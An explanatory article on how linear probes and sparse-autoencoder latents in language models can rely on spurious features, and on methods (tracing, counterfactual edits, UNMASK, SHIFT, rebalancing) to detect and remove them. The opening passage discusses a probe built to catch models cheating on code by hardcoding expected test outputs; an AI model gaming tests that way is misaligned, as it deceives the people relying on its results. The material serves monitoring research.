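Tiwari and colleagues also examined a published probe that reads the activations of Qwen3-8B to detect cheating in code, meaning programs that pass the visible tests by hardcoding the expected results. The autoencoder lost most of what this probe relied on. Its latents accounted for only 26% of the probe's average margin on the original activations (1.00 of 3.84), and the reconstruction error accounted for the other 2.84.

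Removing the 50 latents that seemed most important to the probe changed 32.7% of its predictions on reconstructed activations, but only 2.1% on the original activations. Few predictions changed on the original activations because, even if removing latents had eliminated the whole average contribution of 1.00, a margin of 2.84 would have remained, which is enough to keep most predictions the same.

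The deployed probe works on the original activations and hardly depends on these latents, although they do affect the score it gives to reconstructions. Someone who tested explanations of the latents only on reconstructions would therefore wrongly conclude that they had found what drives the probe, even if every description were accurate. Tiwari and colleagues recommend checking how much of the probe's signal the autoencoder preserves before drawing any causal conclusions.

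An explanation can therefore be right about the reconstruction but wrong about the probe, or right about the probe but wrong about the model. To check the explanation of the truth probe, we would have to remove latents from the original activations and see whether the model's answers change, while for the code probe we only need to see whether the same removal changes the probe's output.

### Tracing what feeds a probe

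Both approaches start from the probe's layer. In a study from August 2026, Palit and colleagues traced the computation further back to find out how the network builds the activation that the probe reads. They replaced the main nonlinear part of each layer with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that rebuilds what a layer computes as a sum of latents. Software can then follow each latent's influence through the network. Researchers usually trace this influence back from the next word, but Palit and colleagues traced it back from the probe's score.

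Some latents in Gemma-2-2B feed only the probe, some feed only the next word, and some feed both. Those that feed both are just as important as the others. The table shows the average probe score after removing each set and how often the next word changed.

| Latents removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truth score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
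| Those that feed only the probe | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Those that feed both | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |
| Those that feed only the next word | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that the network detects a concept and chooses its words through separate mechanisms. This conclusion is too strong for truth, where removing the latents that feed both detection and word choice eliminated nearly all of the probe's score. In the smaller model Llama-3.2-1B, removing the latents that fed only the truth probe didn't affect its score. The result for toxicity is stronger, but it covers only the next word. A model could use its detection of an insult later in the reply, for example to decide whether to comment on it.

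The tracing also gives a more detailed picture of what the probes read, and much of it differs from the labels:

- The researchers had chosen toxicity data with paired contexts so that the probe would have to detect intent rather than keywords. But two latents in the very first layer, one for insults about a person's intelligence and one for swear words and slurs, explained much of the score.
- For sentiment, the most informative latent appeared in 87 of 100 cases and was almost equally active on positive and negative texts. Palit and colleagues think that it detects the kind of text, which came from film reviews, rather than whether the text is favourable.
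- For truth, one of the most informative latents responded to place names. The data included false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", so place names may have helped the probe find mismatches in this dataset without helping it elsewhere.

These findings suggest that the probe relies on spurious features but don't prove it. Palit and colleagues inferred what each latent detects from texts that activate it, and a latent for place names could be a necessary part of checking a claim about a capital city. The most informative latents recurred across prompts 6 to 21 times as often as a random latent, but many others appeared only for particular prompts, so a short explanation of the probe would cover the recurring latents and leave out much of the rest. Like any method that relies on a dictionary of features, the tracing can't show features that the transcoder failed to capture.

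### Detecting one concept, changing several

Even a latent that detects exactly what its explanation describes may have broader effects. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment and subject area. They could also control how often two of these properties occurred together, for instance by adding more positive sentences about science.

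This gave them another way to test how correlated data affects a probe. The probes tracked their own concepts steadily until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.5, and they did better than sparse autoencoders up to about 0.9. In the contests between features, however, the two features always occurred together, and the probes usually followed the stronger one. A small share of exceptions, where one concept appears without the other, may therefore help a great deal. With hundreds of thousands of sentences, though, even a correlation of 0.9 probably leaves thousands of exceptions, while a real dataset may have only a handful.

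Mueller and colleagues compared the latents with the known properties and found that most latents tracked a single concept, so a short description of a latent would usually have been accurate. But each concept was spread over several latents, and a probe generally needed about ten of them to perform at its best, so an explanation of only the best latent would have been incomplete.

They then set the best latent for each concept to five times its highest normal strength and used probes on the last layer to see which concepts changed. The intended concept became stronger, but unrelated ones changed too. They measured selectivity, the size of the intended change divided by the sum of all the unintended changes. With only a weak correlation in the training data, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the model and the type of autoencoder. At 0.25, the unintended changes add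 up to four times the intended one. These changes are spread over about eight other values, such as "past tense" or "news", so each averages about half the size of the intended change.

Each latent affected several concepts by itself, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between latents. When Mueller and colleagues changed two latents at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. The side effects might be smaller in ordinary use, because five times the normal maximum is an extreme setting and a probe on the last layer is only a stand-in for what the model would write. But a latent that responds only to positive sentences could still affect tense or subject area when someone removes or strengthens it, and people reading its explanation wouldn't know this.

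## How is a suspected spurious feature confirmed and removed?

An explanation of a probe is a hypothesis about how its scores will change when the input changes. If a harmful-intent probe "responds to instructions rather than questions", then rewriting a harmful instruction as an equally harmful question should lower its score. If the score stays the same, the explanation is wrong. If it drops, the size of the drop shows how much sentence form matters, and repeating the measurement after a repair can show whether the repair worked.

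### Separating intent from sentence form

Smith and colleagues' harmful examples contained no questions. Suppose someone trains a probe on an even more lopsided dataset, in which every harmful request is an instruction and every harmless one is a question. They then collect 50 new texts for each of the four combinations (harmful instructions, harmful questions, harmless instructions and harmless questions) and average the probe's scores within each. The numbers are invented.

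| | Instructions | Questions | Effect of form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | +3.0 | −1.5 | 4.5 |
| Harmless | +1.0 | −3.0 | 4.0 |
| Effect of intent | 2.0 | 1.5 | |

Among texts of the same form, harmful ones score 2.0 or 1.5 points higher than harmless ones, so the average effect of intent is 1.75. Among texts with the same intent, instructions score 4.5 or 4.0 points higher than questions, so the average effect of form is 4.25. The two effects add up to 6.0, the gap between harmful instructions and harmless questions. Form therefore accounts for about 71% of the separation that made the probe seem accurate. With the usual cut-off of zero, the probe would miss the typical harmful question and flag the typical harmless instruction. But the explanation "detects instructions" would be incomplete, because intent also affects the score.

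Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error of each effect is about 0.2.

Average scores can reveal a dependence that accuracy hides, even when the test includes all four groups. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why. If a text gets 1 point for harmful intent and another 0.5 for being an instruction, harmful texts score 1 or 1.5 and harmless ones score 0 or 0.5. Every harmful text ranks above every harmless one, so the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the score also depends on form. Real scores are noisier, so a dependence of this size would cause errors.

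A weakness of comparing groups is that the texts may differ in more than intent and form. For example, harmful questions from an internet forum might be shorter than harmful instructions from a test set. Editing a question into an instruction, or the reverse, avoids most of these differences because the request stays the same.

### Proposing, screening and editing

*UNMASK* automates the whole process for text classifiers, from the first suspicion to the edits:

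1. A language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes recurring surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task, each with a line of code to detect it.
2. The code runs on the texts, and a second language model checks whether the results match the pattern's description. The first model rewrites faulty code, and a program merges near-duplicates.
3. A statistical test measures how well each pattern predicts a label. The pattern stays on the list only if the association also holds on a separate part of the data.
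4. The classifier runs on examples that contain the pattern but have a different correct label from the one it predicts. If the classifier relies on the pattern, it should wrongly choose the predicted label more often here than on examples without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o removes the pattern from a sample of texts with as small an edit as possible. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label hasn't changed. If an edit fails either check, GPT-4o tries again with feedback.
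6. The classifier's probability for the predicted label before the edit is compared with its probability afterwards. The researchers count a pattern as verified if removing it lowers this probability by more than 3 percentage points on average and the difference is statistically significant.

Step 4 takes little work because it needs no new texts, but it can't establish the cause, because examples that contain a pattern may also share something else that misleads the classifier. The edits are therefore necessary.

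The researchers applied this to BERT and RoBERTa, which they had fine-tuned on MNLI. Each example in this dataset is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The language model proposed 625 patterns. After checking and merging, 172 remained, and the researchers selected ten. The table shows five of them. The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with its label in the data, with 1 meaning no association.

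| Pattern | Label it predicts | Odds ratio | Change in probability after removal | Verified for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Both models |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | Neither | 3.3 | −11.1 points | Both models |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Both models |
| "All" or a similar word in one sentence, "none" or similar in the other | Contradicts | 8.1 | −10.1 points | BERT only |
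| "Always" or similar in the first sentence, "never" or similar in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | Neither model |

The researchers verified nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six of those nine for RoBERTa. The other three had effects of less than 3 points on RoBERTa, although both models had learned from the same data. We therefore can't tell which classifiers will rely on a spurious pattern just by finding it in a dataset.

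The researchers draw the same conclusion from the last row, where the strongest association in the data failed verification. That result is less convincing because the test may have had too few examples. Removing the pattern changed the probability almost as much as removing negation did, but only about 20 of the 5,000 sampled pairs would contain the pattern.

The researchers treat each figure, including the −15 points, as an upper limit, for two reasons. If two sentences share many words, GPT-4o may have to rewrite most of one sentence to leave no more than two shared words. When a text contained several of the ten patterns, GPT-4o also removed them together, so the separate effects of the three patterns that concern shared words are unknown.

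As a check, the method was run on film reviews, where the patterns it found were lists of words such as "brilliant" and "stupid". When GPT-4o removed these words but preserved the reviewer's opinion, the predictions changed by less than 1 point on average, and no pattern passed the test. GPT-4o probably replaced one positive word with another, so this shows only that the classifier didn't depend on those particular words. It's still reassuring that the method can reject every pattern it finds.

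No test of this kind can decide whether a feature is spurious, though, so someone who understands the label has to. In a dataset of comments labelled for toxicity, the researchers verified ten patterns. Several were mentions of a religion, race or sexual orientation, which shouldn't make a comment toxic. But the largest effect, about −67 points, came from words such as "idiot", and insults are part of what the label means. The method also misses anything that a line of code can't detect, such as a sarcastic tone.

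### Equally accurate probes with different sensitivities

*UNMASK* covers fine-tuned classifiers, whereas Klein used edits to measure how much equally accurate probes differ in their reliance on an unwanted feature. In each of four settings, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B and 70 on those of Gemma-2-9B. The probes differed in layer, training method and configuration. In the main experiment, 90% of the positive training texts and 10% of the negative ones had the unwanted feature.

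Klein then edited the unwanted feature in test texts and measured the average change in score. The sensitivity is this change divided by the gap between the two classes' average scores on balanced data. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits cause no net change, and 1 means they move the score as far as a change of class would. The invented harmful-intent probe would have a sensitivity of 4.25 / 1.75, or about 2.4, if edits had the same effect as the differences between groups. The table covers the Qwen probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best probe's, which was between 0.966 and 0.998.

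| Texts | Probe's concept | Unwanted feature | Equivalent probes | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 9 | 0.54–0.83 |
| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 65 | 0.09–0.42 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Writing in the first person | 27 | 0.11–0.22 |
| Product reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | 45 | 0.03–0.12 |

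Changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score more than halfway to the other class for all nine restaurant probes. Among 65 equally accurate biography probes, the most sensitive to gender was more than four times as sensitive as the least. Among all reasonably accurate probes, higher accuracy went with lower sensitivity in some settings and higher sensitivity in others, so accuracy does not show which probe is less sensitive.

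In the two rows about product reviews, the probes relied more on first-person writing than on negation, even though both features were equally correlated with the label in the training data. Negation is ordinarily about twice as common in negative reviews as in positive ones (64% against 30%), while first-person writing is equally common in both. Whether a feature is normally related to the concept is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe will use it, and the correlation in the probe's training data matters more.

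### Edits that change too much

An edit that changes several features at once doesn't show which one the probe detects. Turning "How do I pick a lock?" into "Explain how to pick a lock." changes a question into a command, but it also changes the first words and the punctuation. If the score rises, a researcher would still have to remove just the question mark from the original to find out whether the probe detects questions or punctuation. This check is especially important for a probe that reads only the last token, which may be the punctuation mark.

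Sometimes a feature can't be edited without changing the meaning of the text in other ways. Klein tried replacing mentions of Muslims or gay people with mentions of Christians or straight people in comments labelled for toxicity. Two language models judged whether each edit had changed anything else, and both accepted only 13% of the edits. The edits often changed what the comment claimed, for example when a comment was about a baker who discriminated against a gay couple. By contrast, both models accepted 93% of edits that swapped the gender in a biography.

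Negation is difficult to remove on its own, because replacing "not good" with "bad" also makes the opinion harsher. When Klein trained probes on balanced data, removing a negation slightly raised their score for a negative opinion, the opposite of what reliance on negation would cause. Klein suspects that the probes were picking up the harsher wording. Two further language models checked a sample of the negation edits that both judges had accepted, and flagged 12 to 22% for changing the opinion, its strength or a fact, or for producing broken text.

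Klein also tested the judges by planting errors in good edits. When the error reversed the opinion, at most 10% of the edits passed both judges. When it only made the opinion stronger or weaker, one judge alone accepted 58 to 68% of the edits, but at most 18% passed both. Using two judges from different model families therefore helps catch errors, though it also discards many good edits. Compared with human labels for the restaurant reviews, the judges rejected half of the correct edits.

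Another safeguard is a placebo, an edit that should change neither feature. Klein replaced neutral words with synonyms, which typically shifted scores by 1–6% of the gap between classes. A sensitivity of 0.42 is well above that range, while 0.03 falls within it. The restaurant reviews are the least certain case because people had rewritten them more heavily than the placebos, and the judges accepted only 41% of the edits. Sensitivities there were higher with all the edits included, at 0.61–1.15 for the most accurate Qwen probes compared with 0.46–0.89 for accepted edits only, but the ranking of the probes hardly changed.

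The *UNMASK* researchers checked their edits too. In a sample of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

### Repairing the data

The most direct remedy is to break the correlation in the training data and retrain the probe, as in paired training. When Klein did this, sensitivity fell to between −0.08 and 0.08 for the most accurate probes on biographies and product reviews. It fell less for the restaurant reviews, to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. There, the directions for food and service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so a probe that points towards good service also points partly towards good food. Balanced data can't fully separate features that the network represents so similarly.

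If balanced training data isn't available, researchers can still choose a better probe. The usual choice is the probe with the highest AUROC on development data. Klein compared it with the probe that had the highest AUROC on examples where the concept and the unwanted feature disagree, such as the harmful questions and harmless instructions in the invented example. Selecting a probe on these examples only requires labels for the unwanted feature, not edits. For the Qwen probes, this method reduced sensitivity from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurant reviews and from 0.22 to 0.13 on biographies, and it never lowered the average AUROC by more than about 0.01.

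Klein also tried removing the unwanted feature's direction from the activations before training. When probes trained this way were among the candidates, the same rule reduced sensitivity to 0.34 on restaurant reviews and 0.03 on biographies, with an even smaller loss of accuracy. But this kind of removal can do damage in other settings. When *UNMASK* erased the directions of its verified patterns from BERT, accuracy on ordinary MNLI examples fell by about 15 points.

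Rebalancing was more successful. It uses the code that detects each pattern to sort the training examples into groups. One rebalancing method, Deep Feature Reweighting, freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on equal numbers of examples from each group, which amounts to training a new probe. In toxic comment classification, it raised BERT's accuracy on the worst group from 59% to 72%. An earlier study reported 70% with groups that people had labelled by hand. The same method didn't help on MNLI, perhaps because retraining one layer can't undo patterns that involve both sentences in a pair. Another method, which retrains the whole model, raised accuracy by 12.6 points on a test set designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words, but it did much worse than Deep Feature Reweighting on toxic comments.

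### Deleting latents

SHIFT, introduced by Marks and colleagues in 2024, works without balanced data or labels for the spurious feature. A person looks at the sparse autoencoder latents that most influence a classifier, decides which are irrelevant to the task, and removes those from the activations. For a linear probe, this subtracts each removed latent's contribution, z(w · d), from the score. Suppose the harmful-intent probe depends on a latent for questions, which lowers the score of every question by 4.0. Removing it raises the average score from −1.5 to +2.5 for harmful questions and from −3.0 to +1.0 for harmless ones. The effect of form falls from 4.25 to 0.25.

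However, the effect of intent stays at 1.75. All four averages are now above zero, so the cut-off has to move to about 1.9. With a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, the AUROC was 0.998 on the original data and is now about 0.8. Deletion stops the probe from relying on questions but doesn't make it better at detecting harm, which retraining on balanced data might do.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automated test of autoencoders, which later became part of the benchmark SAEBench. In one version, they train a probe to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They rank the latents by their contribution to the gap between the two classes. A language model then looks at texts that activate each latent and judges whether the latent has to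 do with the profession. Finally, they delete the latents judged irrelevant and test the probe on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data − accuracy before)

For example, if deletion raised accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a probe trained on balanced data reached 95%, the score would be (81 − 60) / (95 − 60) = 0.6.

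Deleting latents made biased probes more accurate in both language models tested, and newer types of autoencoder did better than the original type. The language model that judged the latents' relevance was only moderately reliable. Even after the researchers adjusted its instructions, its chance-corrected agreement with a person was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 1 is perfect. It tended to overlook real connections, and SHIFT would delete any latent that the model wrongly judged unrelated to the profession.

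Karvonen and colleagues also tried choosing the latents without reading anything, by training a second probe to detect gender and deleting the latents that contributed most to it. This was faster and a good substitute for the original procedure. But it requires gender labels, and anyone who has those can often rebalance the data instead, so SHIFT is most useful for a spurious feature that nobody has labelled. The probes in this test took the autoencoder's reconstruction as input instead of the original activation. In Tiwari and colleagues' code probe, removing latents had a large effect on reconstructions and almost none on the original activations, so success on this test may not carry over to a deployed probe.

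### Keeping only the latents that sound relevant

Kantamneni and colleagues relied more directly on written explanations in their pruning experiment, where o1 ranked a probe's latents by their descriptions. The ranking for "living room" seems sensible, with "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" last.

Keeping only the top-ranked latent gained just 0.024 on the French translations, and that latent itself lost about 15 times as much from translation. The 0.052 gain from pruning was on a logical inference task.

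On the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, Kantamneni and colleagues report that pruning increased the AUROC by 0.077, yet they conclude from this that the task needs all eight latents. Only a decrease would support that conclusion, so "increases" is probably a mistake. If the increase were real, pruning would have helped on all three tasks.

Pruning couldn't solve the main problem with "living room" because the latent that failed on French also had the most relevant description. The researchers exposed the failure by translating the phrase, a counterfactual edit applied to a latent instead of a probe. Testing each latent that a probe depends on with a similar edit would guide pruning better than the descriptions alone. Even then, pruning can only remove latents, and this probe needed one that responds to the French phrase.

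### When exceptions are rare

Most of these remedies need some examples in which the spurious feature doesn't match the label. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested what happens when such examples are scarce. They trained image classifiers on tasks such as recognising a smile when nearly all the smiling faces had a bold watermark, or detecting cancer when most of the cancerous tissue came from one hospital. In eight of the nine tests, each rare combination of feature and label had only eight training images and two validation images.

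The table compares five remedies by accuracy, averaged over the four combinations of label and spurious feature and then over the nine tests. The methods that need to know which images contain the spurious feature were given correct annotations.

| Method | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | | 64.7% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal groups | 68.8% |
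| Group DRO | Trains further, with more weight on groups that have large errors | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | Removes the feature's direction from the activations | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | Trains further, with a penalty for sensitivity to that direction | 78.9% |
| CFKD | Adds edited images that expose the classifier's mistakes | 84.1% |

CFKD uses an image generator to make counterfactual edits, changing each picture just enough to change the classifier's answer. A teacher then decides whether the correct label has changed too. If only a spurious feature such as a watermark has changed, CFKD adds the edited picture to the training data with its original label. These pictures supply rare combinations of feature and label, so the method can work even when the original data contains none.

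The comparison favours CFKD, which Bender helped develop. In practice CFKD's teacher would be a human expert, but here it was a classifier trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information the other methods lacked. Deep Feature Reweighting was also at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using new images, but Delzer and Bender reused training images, most of which the classifier already classified correctly. In the one test with 93 images per group instead of eight, Deep Feature Reweighting reached 82.7%, close to CFKD's 83.9%. In one of the two cancer tests, CFKD didn't improve the average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42% to 36%.

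If a rare combination has only two validation images, measured accuracy on it can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Delzer and Bender consider this a serious obstacle, because people use the same validation data to choose a method's settings and to decide when to stop training. Someone with so few examples of the combination may do better to collect or write more before trying any of the remedies.

Finding the spurious feature was harder still. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison without giving the methods labels for which images contained it. They used SpRAy, which groups images by the similarity of their heat maps, so that images on which the classifier uses the same strategy should end up together. This gave usable groups in only five of the nine tests, and the researchers had usually drawn those groups by hand, knowing what they were looking for. In one cancer test, SpRAy picked out a black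 bar that appeared only in images of healthy tissue. In portraits, it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. The classifiers may have relied on these features too, but the researchers had no labels for them and couldn't measure whether any of the remedies would have removed them.
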